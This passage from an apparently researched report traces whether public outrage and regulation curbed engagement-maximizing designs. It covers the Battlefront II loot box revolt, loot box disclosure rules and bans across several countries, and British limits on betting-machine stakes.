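The leak's own effect is harder to measure. State attorneys general had objected to Instagram Kids before the Journal published anything, and they can demand documents without a whistleblower's help, as they did with TikTok. The leak probably led the states to sue Meta sooner and with a stronger case, but they might have sued anyway. Even if Haugen's disclosures led to everything that followed, Meta took three years to introduce Teen Accounts, and by then it was responding to lawsuits and a bill in Congress as well as to bad press.

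Leaks and exposés also gave companies a reason to guard their research. Volichenko testified that Instagram staff routinely marked documents as confidential legal advice if the company would not want the public to see them. Messages shown in the same trial suggested that Meta's lawyers had advised designers to limit the data in a presentation for Mosseri to reduce his "litigation exposure". Mosseri denied knowing about that exchange. If such practices spread, future whistleblowers will find less material to copy.

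## The 2017 Star Wars Battlefront II loot box revolt

Social media companies mostly responded to bad publicity by adding reminders and optional settings. Video game players got more in November 2017, when Electronic Arts (EA), a large American publisher, turned off all in-game purchases in *Star Wars Battlefront II* the night before the game's worldwide release. Four months later, EA permanently stopped selling advantages in the game. This is one of the best examples of customers forcing a company to remove an engagement-maximizing design, but in the same years EA earned more and more from a similar system in its football games.

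### What EA was selling

Battlefront II was a $60 game in which people mostly fought one another online. Players could spend real money on a currency called Crystals and use it to buy loot boxes called crates. A crate might hold costumes or gestures, but might also hold Star Cards, which helped in a fight. One card in Microsoft's *STAR WARS™ Battlefront™ II Starter Pack* listing reduces the damage the villain Darth Maul takes during one of his attacks. Critics call this kind of system "pay to win" because somebody who spends more has a better chance of beating somebody who spends less.

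Players also had to unlock famous characters, called heroes, with credits. They earned credits mostly by playing, though they could pay to speed this up. Digital Trends reported that one Reddit user had kept a spreadsheet and estimated that the most expensive heroes would take nearly 40 hours each. That implies about 1,500 credits an hour, which is the rate used to calculate the hours in this table. The prices, which EA cut on 13 November, come from PCGamesN and Game Informer (2017).

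| Hero | Original price in credits | Hours of play | Price after the cut | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Skywalker or Darth Vader | 60,000 | 40 | 15,000 | 10 |
| Emperor Palpatine, Chewbacca or Leia Organa | 40,000 | 27 | 10,000 | 7 |
| Iden Versio | 20,000 | 13 | 5,000 | 3 |
| All six | 260,000 | 173 | 65,000 | 43 |

The estimate assumes that someone plays only the main online mode, so a player who also completed the game's challenges might have needed less time. According to GamesRadar's *This is the strange, sad story of Star Wars Battlefront 2* (2017), EA explained that it had priced the heroes to keep people playing for a long time.

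### Five days in November

Players who tested the game more than a month before its release complained that it had too many ways to charge people who had already paid $60. EA responded by making some features easier to get without paying, as The Wall Street Journal's *EA Halts In-Game Sales for 'Star Wars Battlefront' Sequel* (2017) recounts. Subscribers to an EA service then got early access to the finished game, and some of them began counting the hours of play needed to unlock content without paying.

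On Sunday 12 November, a Reddit user started a thread titled "Seriously? I paid 80$ to have Vader locked?" An EA representative replied that the company wanted to give players "a sense of pride and accomplishment", as quoted in Stevivor's *EA reduces cost of Star Wars Battlefront 2’s locked characters by 75%*. By the next morning the reply had a score of −306,000. *‘Star Wars: Battlefront II’ Controversy Escalates to Death Threats* (Chris Morris, 2017) reports that the previous lowest score for a Reddit comment was −24,000. The reply's score later fell to about −671,000.

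EA cut the hero prices by 75% on Monday. John Wasilczyk, an executive producer at DICE, the EA studio that developed the game, said DICE had used data from the public test to set the original prices but clearly needed to change more (Fortune, 2017). EA also lowered the reward for finishing the story campaign to 5,000 credits, enough for only the cheapest hero. The price cut shortened the wait for heroes, but players could still buy crates for the Star Cards inside, and the anger continued.

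Disney, which owns Star Wars and had licensed it to EA, got involved that week. Its executives were upset at how the outrage reflected on Star Wars, and its chief executive, Robert Iger, was alarmed. Jimmy Pitaro, who ran Disney's consumer products and interactive media, sent EA a message setting out Disney's concerns. The Wall Street Journal attributes this account to one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

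On Thursday 16 November, EA turned off all in-game purchases until further notice. Oskar Gabrielson, the head of DICE, acknowledged in *An Update on Star Wars Battlefront II* that players were worried about unfair advantages, and apologized. The game came out worldwide the next day.

EA told investors that it did not expect halting in-game purchases to have "a material impact" on its forecast of $5.1 billion in revenue for the financial year, according to the filing quoted in PC Invasion's *EA tells investors turning off Battlefront 2’s in-game purchases won’t harm earnings* (2017). A Morgan Stanley analyst thought the halt made EA less likely to miss its target for copies sold.

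The players' influence is hard to separate from Disney's. Disney was reacting to the players' anger and would probably have had no reason to write without it. But before Disney's reported message, EA had responded only by making heroes easier to unlock and making other adjustments. Lawmakers mostly joined in later, so they had less influence on the November decision.

### What the revolt cost EA

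EA shipped 9 million copies in the launch quarter. It had planned for 10 million, and the previous Battlefront game had reached 13 million in the same period in 2015, according to GameSpot's *Star Wars: Battlefront 2 Underperforms, Microtransactions Coming Back*. The comparison with 2015 overstates the revolt's damage, because EA had already planned for a drop of 3 million. The million copies by which it missed its plan would have brought in at most $60 million at full price, or a little over 1% of its revenue that year. EA named the controversy as one factor in the shortfall.

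Early sales figures in the United States looked worse. The analyst Michael Pachter had expected 1.72 million copies in the first month, but the research firm NPD counted 882,000, as Chris Morris (2017) reported in *The Force Is Weak With EA's 'Star Wars Battlefront II' Game*. NPD's count excluded downloads, which Pachter estimated at another 588,000.

The lost income from crates may have been larger than the lost sales. In *Will Electronic Arts' Waffling Torpedo Star Wars Battlefront's Revenue?*, David Z. Morris (2017) suggested that crate income might have rivalled the $650 million that EA made from purchases in its FIFA football games. This was a journalist's guess, and EA's unchanged forecast suggests that it was not counting on nearly that much in the first few months.

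Investors were more alarmed at first. By 29 November the episode had wiped more than $3 billion off EA's market value, according to *Here's Why EA's 'Star Wars Battlefront II' Debacle Has Spooked Investors* (Meyer, 2017). That was roughly 9% of its value. But the shares also fell the day after EA turned the purchases off, so some investors may have been reacting to that decision rather than to unhappy customers. The damage didn't last, and over the year to the end of March 2018 EA's shareholders earned a return of 35%, against 14% for the S&P 500.

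Turning off the purchases did not make the game less absorbing either. People spent twice as much time playing it in its first three months as they had playing the 2015 game in its first three.

### The redesign

EA had always said that purchases would return. But when it redesigned the game in March 2018, it announced in *Revamped Progression is Coming Soon* that players could get Star Cards, and anything else that affected combat, only by playing. Crystals returned in April, but players could spend them only on changes to a character's appearance, according to PlayStation Blog's *Star Wars Battlefront II Night on Endor Update, Limited-Time Ewok Hunt Mode*. Buyers now chose the appearance they wanted instead of paying for a chance at it.

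This was a correction, because EA removed paid, random advantages from the game for all players and never brought them back. EA kept the crates, filled them with items such as victory poses, and gave them to players who logged in each day or completed challenges, as New Game Network's *Progression changes coming to Star Wars Battlefront II* describes. Players could not lose money on the free crates, but the crates were still a variable reward for coming back.

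Players probably deserve less credit for the redesign than for the November shut-off. By March, Belgian authorities were reportedly considering whether to treat paid crates as gambling, and a Hawaii state legislator wanted to ban them. David Z. Morris (2018), in *Electronic Arts Will Not Sell ‘Loot Crates’ in Star Wars: Battlefront II*, thought lawmakers might have influenced EA as much as consumers did.

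### Battle passes and the return of loot boxes

EA became more careful with its next shooting games. Its design chief, Patrick Söderlund, said the company now reviewed loot boxes and other ways of charging players before releasing a game, according to TechRadar's *EA says it 'made mistakes' with Star Wars Battlefront 2*. DICE's *Battlefield V*, released in 2018, had no in-game purchases at launch, according to GameSpot's *Battlefront 2 Was A Great Game Clouded In Controversy, EA CEO Says*. Warner Bros. also removed the paid loot boxes from *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* in 2018, after that game faced its own backlash.

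Many other games moved to the battle pass, in which the player pays a fixed price for a season lasting a few weeks or months and unlocks a published list of rewards by playing. *Fortnite*, a free shooting game, made the format famous from late 2017. Its enormous earnings gave other publishers good reason to copy it, so little of the change can be credited to the *Battlefront* revolt.

A battle pass removes the gamble, since buyers know what they can get, but it still pressures them to keep playing. Someone who buys a pass and loses interest halfway through the season may miss rewards they have already paid for, which gives them a reason to keep logging in. By the definition used here, the battle pass is therefore an engagement-maximizing design, even though it corrects the random reward.

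A company can easily reverse such a change, as Blizzard did with its shooting game *Overwatch*. The original game sold loot boxes containing cosmetic items. Its sequel, *Overwatch 2*, launched in October 2022 with a battle pass and a shop instead, and some players complained that they now had to pay for the kind of items they used to get from free boxes. Blizzard had dropped loot boxes by choice and was free to restore them, which it did in February 2025. The return was only partial, because players initially earned the boxes through play and the battle pass rather than buying them one at a time.

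### Ultimate Team

Ultimate Team, a mode in EA's sports games, is a better test of the revolt's reach. Players build a team of real athletes and compete with it. They can earn athletes, trade for them, or buy packs whose contents depend on chance, and a stronger team has an advantage. EA was therefore selling random advantages in its football games while it apologized for them in Battlefront II. Fortune (2016) had quoted EA's finance chief, Blake Jorgensen, on the mode's appeal: "if we can extend your engagement, we can typically monetize that over time".

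The following figures come from EA's annual reports, as compiled by Game World Observer and Boardroom.

| Financial year ending in March | Ultimate Team revenue | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $587 million | – |
| 2016 | $660 million | +12% |
| 2017 | $775 million | +17% |
| 2018 | $1,180 million | +52% |
| 2019 | $1,369 million | +16% |
| 2020 | $1,491 million | +9% |
| 2021 | $1,623 million | +9% |

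The revolt took place in the middle of the 2018 financial year, when revenue from Ultimate Team rose by about $405 million. That is nearly seven times the most EA could have lost on the missing million copies of Battlefront II. Growth was slower afterwards, which might reflect lingering discomfort with loot boxes, new legal restrictions or the mode's size. The pandemic also boosted revenue in the last of these years by keeping people at home.

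Players also stayed with FIFA Ultimate Team. They played 15% more matches in the last quarter of 2018 than a year earlier (EA, 2019), and nearly 6 million people a day were playing it in December 2020, a record for EA. The mode's share of EA's revenue grew from 16% in the 2017 financial year to 29% in 2021.

EA still described the mode's revenue as "material" in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with American regulators. Sales from EA's football games rose in the last quarter of 2025, partly because of Ultimate Team (EA, 2026). Across all of EA's games, revenue from live services, which include in-game purchases and subscriptions, fell 3%, from $5.55 billion in the 2024 financial year to $5.38 billion in 2026 (*Segment and Revenue Information*, 2026). These figures show no sign of a mass refusal to pay. Outsiders may find it harder to follow EA's revenue in future, because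 investors including Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund took the company private in August 2026.

### Why the revolt worked in one game

EA owned both products, and both let people pay for a random advantage. Several differences could explain why only one of them changed.

| Condition | Battlefront II | Ultimate Team |
|---|---|---|
| Players can see the problem early | They counted the hours before the worldwide release | They learn what a good team costs them only by opening packs |
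| People who buy no boxes have a grievance | Opponents with bought cards can beat them | The same, but they can play the football game's other modes |
| Customers can still refuse a large payment | Most of the $60 sales were still to come | Partly: a new edition appears each year, but packs sell all year round |
| A powerful partner objects | Disney, according to one unnamed source | EA has more than 300 football licences, so no one partner controls the whole game |
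| The company can afford to give in | EA expected no material effect on its forecast | The mode supplied 16% of revenue in 2017, and later 29% |

Ultimate Team also attracted less anger. David Z. Morris cites the games site Eurogamer's explanation that FIFA's players were older and more casual. They may also have got used to the packs over several years, whereas Battlefront's fans encountered a new system in a series they already loved.

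Even a large revolt against Ultimate Team would have been less likely to succeed, because EA had much more to lose. EA warned in its 2021 annual report that anything that disrupted the mode would hurt its results "to a disproportionate extent" (GamesIndustry.biz, *Ultimate Team modes make up 29% of EA's business*). Ordinary players also have less bargaining power when a company earns its money from repeated purchases. Everyone who refused to buy Battlefront II cost EA the price of a game. If spending on packs is as concentrated as spending on online gambling, thousands of people who rarely buy one could quit Ultimate Team without reducing EA's income much.

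EA's handling of another game hints that Disney mattered in the Battlefront case. In the same week as the shut-off, EA answered complaints about *Need for Speed Payback*, a racing game Disney had no part in, by increasing rewards and making some items appear more often. It adjusted the system without removing it, much as it had done with Battlefront's heroes on the Monday. But the anger over *Payback* was also much smaller, so Disney's absence may not be why EA kept the system.

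One success and one close comparison aren't enough to show which of these conditions a revolt needs to succeed, but they help explain why outrage has achieved less on social media. Instagram users have no $60 purchase to cancel, and Meta earns its money from the feed that critics want changed.

Battlefront II may have mattered more to legislators than to other publishers. Politicians and campaigners used it as their main example when they argued for laws against loot boxes. Gambling regulators in Belgium and the Netherlands soon challenged the packs in Ultimate Team, which the players' revolt had not affected.

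## Loot box disclosure rules and bans, and how far companies complied

Belgium's gambling regulator announced in April 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal. In January 2019 EA stopped selling Belgians the in-game currency that buys Ultimate Team packs, but kept selling it elsewhere. China, and later South Korea, let companies keep selling loot boxes if they published the odds, while Britain left the matter mostly to the industry. Publishing the odds informs players but leaves the design in place, so only removing paid boxes counts as a correction. Either kind of rule achieves little if companies ignore it, and a small group of researchers has spent years checking whether they do.

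### How to audit a hundred games

The legal researcher Leon Xiao and colleagues conducted most of these audits. They take the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in a country on a given day, install each one and play for up to an hour, looking for anything that costs real money and gives a random reward. When they find a loot box, they search for its odds, record how a player would reach them and take screenshots that other researchers can check. In the Chinese audit, a second person independently examined 15 of the games and disagreed only once about whether a game had loot boxes.

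This method can overstate compliance, because a game passes if just one of its loot boxes has published odds, and one Chinese game had 433 kinds of box. More thorough studies in China and Britain found that games often left out the odds for their less prominent boxes. An audit also can't show whether the published odds are true or how much players spend.

### Published odds in China and South Korea

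China has required companies to publish loot box odds since May 2017. In *Gaming the system*, Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2021) examined the top 100 games there in June 2020. Of the 91 that sold loot boxes, 87 (95.6%) published the odds, but only five (5.5%) showed them automatically on the screen where players buy the box.

The law allowed companies to publish the odds either in the game or on its official website, and did not say how prominent they had to be. For thirty-five games, the odds were only on the website, usually in a news post that newer posts pushed out of sight. In one game, players had to ask a customer-service bot about "probabilities", in English, to see the odds. Nearly every company obeyed the law, but many players probably never saw the odds.

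South Korea tried self-regulation first. From 2017, an industry body asked companies to publish loot box odds and listed those that didn't each month. It reported compliance above 90%, but the American game *Dota 2* stayed on the list for more than five years. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) also describes how the South Korean company Nexon deliberately published false odds in its game *MapleStory*. The consumer regulator fined Nexon 11.6 billion won (about $8.9 million) in January 2024, after its investigation uncovered internal documents.

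Players protested in large numbers over such failings, and the National Assembly required companies to disclose loot box odds from 22 March 2024. Xiao and Park began their audit that day. They found odds in 76 of the 90 games with loot boxes, but only 31 games either displayed them automatically or had a button that clearly mentioned probabilities. EA's mobile football game had such a button, but it led to an error page.

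| Country and date of audit | Source of the disclosure rule | Games with loot boxes | Share that published odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, mid-2020 | Specific law | 91 | 95.6% |
| Britain, mid-2021 | Apple's rules for its app store | 75 | 64.0% |
| South Korea, spring 2024 | Specific law | 90 | 84.4% |
| Netherlands, mid-2024 | Regulators' reading of general consumer law | 86 | 34.9% |

Compliance was highest in the two countries with a specific law. Simulated casino games, which often publish no odds, are much more common in the Dutch charts and explain some of the gap between South Korea and the Netherlands. Without them, the Dutch rate rises to 48.4%, still far below South Korea's 85.1%. The audits took place in different years, so the table can't isolate the effect of the law. But China's rate was 96.9% in early 2024, so the date of its first audit does not explain its lead.

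South Korea also enforced its law. In the first 100 days, the ratings body responsible, the Game Rating and Administration Committee, checked 1,255 cases and asked companies to fix 266, of which they fixed 185. The culture ministry issued formal orders in five of the remaining cases, all against foreign companies, and none had complied when the committee reported. The penalty for defying an order is up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $14,500), while Nexon's fine under consumer law was 580 times that maximum.

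Almost half of the complaints the committee received alleged that companies had manipulated the odds. A regulator with access to a company's records can investigate such complaints, as the Nexon case showed, but a researcher who can see only the game itself cannot. Since 2025, South Korean law has also let players claim up to three times their losses from a company that deliberately misstates its odds, and has required large foreign publishers to appoint a local representative.

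### Belgium's ban

Belgium acted against paid loot boxes under its existing gambling law, which covers any game in which players stake something, chance plays at least some part, and someone can win or lose. The prize does not have to be money. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes fit this definition and threatened companies with criminal prosecution. Companies could not avoid prosecution by getting a gambling licence, because Belgian law offers none for loot boxes.

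Several well-known companies complied with Belgium's loot box ban. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes there, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*, and Activision Blizzard did not release *Diablo Immortal* in the country. EA kept selling loot boxes in neighbouring countries, which is good evidence that the law caused it to stop in Belgium.

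Most mobile game companies did not comply. Xiao's *Breaking Ban* found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold random rewards in mid-2022, four years after the announcement. Among games rated suitable for children of 12 and over, 80.2% sold them.

The count depends partly on what qualifies as a random reward. Xiao included simulated casino games, in which players pay for chips they can't cash out, because the Gaming Commission confirmed that these are gambling under Belgian law. They made up about 15 of the 100 games. Even if all of them were counted as compliant, about two-thirds of the sample would still have been breaking the rule. The psychologist Veli-Matti Karhulahti, who oversaw the study's peer review, raised a harder case in which players buy a season pass, earn a resource by playing and use it to open a box. In *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium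 despite their “ban”*, Karhulahti (2022) nevertheless called the finding important for authorities considering similar rules.

The audit shows that the ban failed on phones, but not that it failed altogether. It provides little evidence about console and computer games, where some of the best-known companies had obeyed the ban, and it counts each game once, regardless of revenue.

Xiao also tested whether somebody in Belgium could get around the ban by reaching loot boxes intended for British players, and succeeded with several. Two games in the sample, *Governor of Poker 3* and *Dragon Ball Z Dokkan Battle*, used the player's internet address to block purchases from Belgium. A virtual private network, which makes a phone appear to be in another country, got past both blocks. One block also failed briefly at Brussels airport without a virtual private network.

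Xiao expected the most dedicated players to use these methods, and they may also be the highest spenders and the most vulnerable. A reviewer of the study objected that it showed players could get past the block, but not how many did. Some were evidently stopped, because they complained in app store reviews. Xiao and Denoo (2023) set out to analyse those reviews in *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?*. The block may still protect children who don't know how to get past it, even if determined adults can.

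A company that obeys Belgium's loot box ban by withdrawing its game loses its Belgian revenue, while a company that ignores the ban keeps its own and may gain the first company's players. Xiao argues that this makes an unenforced ban worse than ineffective, because games that break the rule replace those that followed it. The ban may also falsely reassure parents who think loot boxes are gone.

The evidence for this replacement is weak. When a company withdraws a game, every game below it on the charts moves up a place, even if none of them gains players. One reviewer pointed out that Nintendo's fans might stop playing instead. Xiao accepted that the argument assumes total spending did not fall after the ban, and nobody has measured whether it did. But companies had a financial reason to ignore the ban whether or not players switched games, because obeying it cost them money and ignoring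 it cost almost nothing.

Belgium's justice minister blamed the lack of enforcement on a shortage of funds and the difficulty of monitoring more than a million games in Apple's store alone. Publicity about the lawbreaking found in the audit had some effect. In the following months, the gaming platform Roblox began withdrawing games with loot boxes from Belgium, and the Japanese publisher Konami apologized to Belgian players for having sold them loot boxes by mistake.

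The ban later held up in court, but enforcement did not improve. In December 2024 the Gaming Commission acknowledged that a general ban had been hard to enforce, and a report on a workshop it had held concluded that such a ban was not desirable. In January 2025 an Antwerp court ruled in a player's case against Apple that paid loot boxes were illegal in Belgium. The court also referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice that might have clarified the legal position of app stores, but the parties settled before the EU court answered.

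### Advertising illegal games to Belgians

A company might leave an old game in the Belgian app store through neglect, but it has to pay to advertise in Belgium. Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the landscape of illegal advertising of loot boxes in Belgium*, searched Meta's public ad library for 372 games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. They compared Belgium with the Netherlands, because a company that advertised in the Netherlands but not in Belgium might be avoiding Belgium to comply with its law.

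The researchers found 176 games that had advertised in at least one of the two countries. Of these, 172 had advertised in Belgium, and the other four appeared to have excluded it. The researchers collected 1,574 advertisements, which users had viewed at least 4.5 million times. About 72% of the advertisements could have reached people under 21, who are too young for most legal online gambling in Belgium.

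The researchers relied on lists of games from earlier studies, so some of these games may have had their loot boxes switched off in Belgium. This is unlikely to explain most of the advertising, given how many games Xiao had found still selling them. The number of views is probably an underestimate, because the researchers looked at no more than ten recent advertisements for each game. A fuller version of the study, *Widespread Illegal Advertising of Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games in Belgium* (Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues, 2025), calls on the regulator to hold social media platforms and app stores accountable. That would be easier than pursuing hundreds of foreign companies, since nearly all mobile games reach players through Apple or Google.

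### The Dutch ruling for EA

The Dutch gambling regulator challenged the same Ultimate Team packs that EA had withdrawn in Belgium. Dutch law requires a licence to offer a game of chance for prizes. The regulator argued that opening a pack was such a game, and that the footballers inside were prizes with a market value because some gamers traded them for money. It imposed penalties of up to €10 million on EA, and a lower court upheld them.

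EA won its appeal on 9 March 2022 at the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The judges decided that opening packs was part of the larger football game rather than a separate game, because most people got their packs by playing and used the footballers in matches. Skill mostly decides those matches, so the court ruled that the game as a whole was not a game of chance and overturned the penalties.

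Belgium and the Netherlands therefore reached opposite results on nearly the same product, mainly because their laws defined gambling differently. After the ruling, Dutch authorities could still use consumer law, which their consumer regulator says requires companies to disclose odds. Two years later, about two-thirds of the top games with loot boxes in the Netherlands did not disclose them.

### The British industry's promises

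The British government concluded in 2022 that loot boxes do not meet the definition of gambling in the Gambling Act 2005. It acknowledged an association between loot boxes and gambling-related harm, but said nobody had established that one caused the other. It asked the industry to improve its protections instead of passing a law.

Apple required games in its store to publish loot box odds. Xiao, Henderson and Newall (2023), in *What are the odds?*, searched harder than an ordinary player would and still found no odds in 36% of the British games they checked. They point out that Apple has a conflict of interest because it takes a 15% to 30% commission on each loot box sale and decides whether to enforce the rule.

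Ukie, the industry's trade body, published further rules in July 2023. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) followed the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games over time to test compliance with three of those rules. It concluded that companies complied poorly and nobody enforced the rules.

Companies also failed at simpler forms of disclosure. Since 2020, American and European ratings bodies have used a label to warn buyers that a game sells random items. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) judged compliance unsatisfactory. In South Korea, 31 games with loot boxes had no such notice on Google's app store. British advertising rules require advertisements to disclose that a game contains loot boxes, but only about 7% of the advertisements in a study of Meta's and TikTok's libraries did. Adding a line of text to an advertisement costs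 very little, so the expense of redesigning a game can't explain this result.

In December 2026, the government also concluded that the industry's measures had not been fully effective, based on research it had commissioned (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, 2026). In a survey of nearly 2,500 children, 45% had spent money on loot boxes, and a third of the parents surveyed lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes. Ministers and the industry agreed a four-point plan covering age checks, awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring. The industry's detailed proposals are due in late January 2027, and the government will consider legislation if progress lags (Tupikova, *UK Loot Box Plan*, 2026).

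### Whether seeing the odds changes spending

The industry argues that disclosure informs buyers without taking away a product many adults enjoy. Players who know the odds can estimate what an item will cost and decide whether it is worth the money. Ukie says that disclosure, age ratings, parental controls and spending limits already help parents make informed choices. Disclosure is also cheap to introduce and, unlike a ban, does not push honest companies out of a market.

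Governments adopted disclosure rules without testing whether they reduce spending. The best available evidence, cited by Xiao and Park, is a survey of Chinese players. Most of those who had seen the odds said their spending had not changed. About 20% said they spent less, and about 10% said they spent more.

The survey relied on players' recollections and had no comparison group that had never seen the odds. The 20% figure is also a share of players, not of spending. In one popular game in China, the top 1% of spenders supplied 26.3% of loot box revenue, so a few big spenders who bought more could offset the savings of many people who rarely bought a box. But if the heaviest spenders were among those who cut down, disclosure would have had a larger effect than the 20% figure suggests.

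Odds can also be hard to use. Many games have what players call a pity timer, which guarantees a rare item after a certain number of purchases. Take the earlier example of a £2 box with a 1% chance of containing the wanted item, and suppose that the game guarantees the item by the hundredth box. The average number of boxes needed is

(1 − 0.99^100) / 0.01 ≈ 63

so the item costs about £127 on average, compared with £200 if there were no guarantee. A player who sees only "1%" can't work this out. The unluckiest 37% or so would still pay the full £200.

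The guarantee also gives players a reason to continue after a run of losses, because each loss brings them closer to the item. On a slot machine, it would be a mistake to believe that losses bring a win closer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that pity timers could strengthen this belief in people who later gamble, but this was speculation when they wrote. In South Korea, 47 games disclosed such a guarantee, but only 12 gave all the details the rules required.

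Clear odds can help players who overestimate their chance of getting a rare item, but a present-biased player may know the odds, plan to stop and still buy another box. A better test of disclosure would show the odds to some players and not to others, then track what they actually spend over several months. Publishers are in the best position to run it because they have the payment records and control what each player sees.

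### Rules for children

Since 2024, governments and ratings bodies have focused increasingly on minors. The United States has no federal loot box law, but the FTC used existing consumer and privacy law against the publisher of *Genshin Impact*, a game in which players pay for random characters. The FTC alleged that the company misled players about the odds and real cost of getting rare characters, and unlawfully collected children's data. In a settlement announced in January 2025, the company agreed to pay $20 million, disclose odds, and stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. It also had to let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, instead of only through several layers of virtual currency. The order applies to only one company, but it restricts what that company can sell to children, which disclosing odds alone does not do.

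Brazil went further with a child-protection law that passed in September 2025 and took effect in March 2026. It bans loot boxes in games aimed at children and adolescents or likely to attract them. Companies that break the law risk fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. Belgium's experience suggests that the ban's effect will depend on whether the authorities check foreign mobile games as well as those of famous publishers.

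Australia changed its age ratings instead. Since September 2024, new games with paid loot boxes have received at least an M rating, which means they are not recommended for children under 15. The rating is only advice, and games already on sale keep their old ratings unless they need a new classification. Xiao and Park criticize exempting older games from loot box rules, because these games keep earning money from loot boxes and adding new ones.

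In June 2026, the European ratings body PEGI introduced a stricter rule under which games that sell random items normally receive a rating of 16 or higher. Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that EA's football game, now called *EA Sports FC*, had previously been rated 3. EA accepted the higher rating on one of its most popular games and kept selling packs, which suggests that a stricter warning to parents was not enough to make it change the design.

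On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would ban the sale of loot boxes to under-18s in games directed at minors, or where the company knows with reasonable certainty that the player is a minor. It would also ban selling minors a competitive advantage. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but companies would have to show the odds and offer a simple way to switch the boxes off. A separate enforcement reform would allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*).

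Two industry groups called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". Germany's games association objects that it would treat a 17-year-old like a 6-year-old. The industry also fears that the law would treat every game rated below 18 as directed at children. PEGI now rates games with loot boxes 16, so the ban would then cover them, and a publisher would need an 18 rating to keep selling loot boxes. Some critics think the proposal is too weak, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

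The European Parliament and member states can still amend the proposal, and companies would have 12 months to prepare after it became law. If it passes unchanged, EA will have to remove paid packs for minors across the EU or risk a fine based on its worldwide revenue.

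## Great Britain's limits on betting machines and online slots

Belgium struggled to enforce its loot box ban against hundreds of foreign game companies. Britain's Gambling Commission has an easier task, because companies need its licence to take bets from British customers. Between 2015 and 2025, new rules restricted betting-shop machines twice and online slots twice. Since compliance is less of a worry, the main question is whether customers lost less money or came to less harm.

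### What a game can cost in an hour

The house edge is the share of stakes that the operator keeps on average. It gives a simple formula for what a player can expect to lose:

expected loss per hour = stake × games per hour × house edge

For years, British bookmakers offered roulette at up to £100 a spin on fixed-odds betting terminals (FOBTs), touch-screen machines in betting shops. A player could bet every 20 seconds, or 180 times an hour. A roulette wheel with a single zero has 37 numbers but pays out as if it had 36, so the house edge is 1/37, or about 2.7%. Somebody who always bet the maximum would stake £18,000 an hour and could expect to lose £486. The table gives the same calculation for other stakes and games, assuming a house edge of 4% for slots.

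| Game | Highest stake | Seconds per game | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOBT roulette before 2019 | £100 | 20 | £486 |
| The same, for a player who stays at £50 | £50 | 20 | £243 |
| FOBT roulette since 2019 | £2 | 20 | £9.72 |
| Slots on the same terminal | £2 | 2.5 | £115 |
| Online slots since 2025, aged 25 and over | £5 | 2.5 | £288 |
| Online slots since 2025, aged 18 to 24 | £2 | 2.5 | £115 |

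Few people play at the maximum stake and speed for an hour. Roulette spins on the terminals took about 37 seconds on average, according to the *Evaluation of Gaming Machine (Circumstances of Use) (Amendment) Regulations 2015* (2016) by DCMS, the government department responsible for gambling. At that pace the £486 falls to about £261.

Unlucky players can also lose far more than the average. A player who bet £100 on red every 20 seconds for an hour would lose more than £1,800 about one time in six, if their money lasted. With £2 bets, an equally unlucky hour would cost about £37.

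Losses depend on the speed of play as well as the stake. At £2 a game, slots can cost a player about twelve times as much per hour as roulette on the same betting terminal, mostly because the player can bet eight times as often.

### The £50 rule of 2015

Betting shops began installing FOBTs in large numbers in 2001, after a tax change made it worthwhile to offer games with a small house edge. According to *FOB-Ts in British betting shops* (Forrest and McHale, 2017), it was unclear at first whether gambling regulation covered the machines. In 2003 the regulator and the bookmakers' trade body avoided a legal fight by agreeing that each shop could have up to four machines, with a top stake of £100 and at least 20 seconds between bets. The Gambling Act 2005 then put the stake and speed limits into law.

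By 2016 betting shops had nearly 35,000 of the terminals, which brought in more than 55% of the shops' gross gambling yield. Bookmakers therefore had little commercial reason to make the machines slower or cheaper to play.

The government's first restriction, which took effect on 6 April 2015, required anyone staking more than £50 on a spin to use an account with verified contact details or get approval from staff at the counter. The maximum stake stayed at £100. Forrest and McHale describe the rule as a nudge, a small obstacle that discourages a choice without forbidding it.

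They tested its effects with weekly data from the machines' manufacturers, covering February 2014 to October 2016. Bets above £50 dropped steeply as soon as the rule took effect, and eighteen months later the amount staked on them was still less than half its earlier level. But once players had adjusted, the amount staked just below £50 had risen by almost as much as the amount above £50 had fallen. Players were spreading similar sums over more spins, and sessions of more than 45 minutes became more common. The average speed of play continued to rise, so people didn't seem to be thinking harder about each bet.

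Sessions that ended in losses of hundreds of pounds also became more frequent, but they were already increasing before the rule, so Forrest and McHale did not blame the rule. They thought it unlikely that the rule had reduced harm.

DCMS was more positive, but had data for only the first six months. Compared with the same months of 2014, the amount bet in stakes above £50 fell by £6.2 billion, while the amount bet in stakes of £40 to £50 rose by £5.1 billion. DCMS thought this was broadly what a successful policy would produce, because players who stayed below £50 might be exercising more control. They might also have been avoiding registration. Staff approved higher stakes in only about 1% of sessions, and players used verified accounts in 5% to 7%. Forrest and McHale's longer study is more convincing because it shows that players later made up nearly all of the missing stakes.

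Neither evaluation had a control group, because the rule applied to every betting shop in Great Britain. The government had also raised the tax on these machines from 20% to 25% five weeks earlier, and bookmakers were introducing warnings and optional limits. DCMS estimated that machine revenue was about 6% below its previous trend, but it couldn't say how much of this was due to the rule. The shift in stakes is much easier to attribute to the rule, because a tax rise would not make players favour bets just below £50.

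### The cut to £2 in 2019

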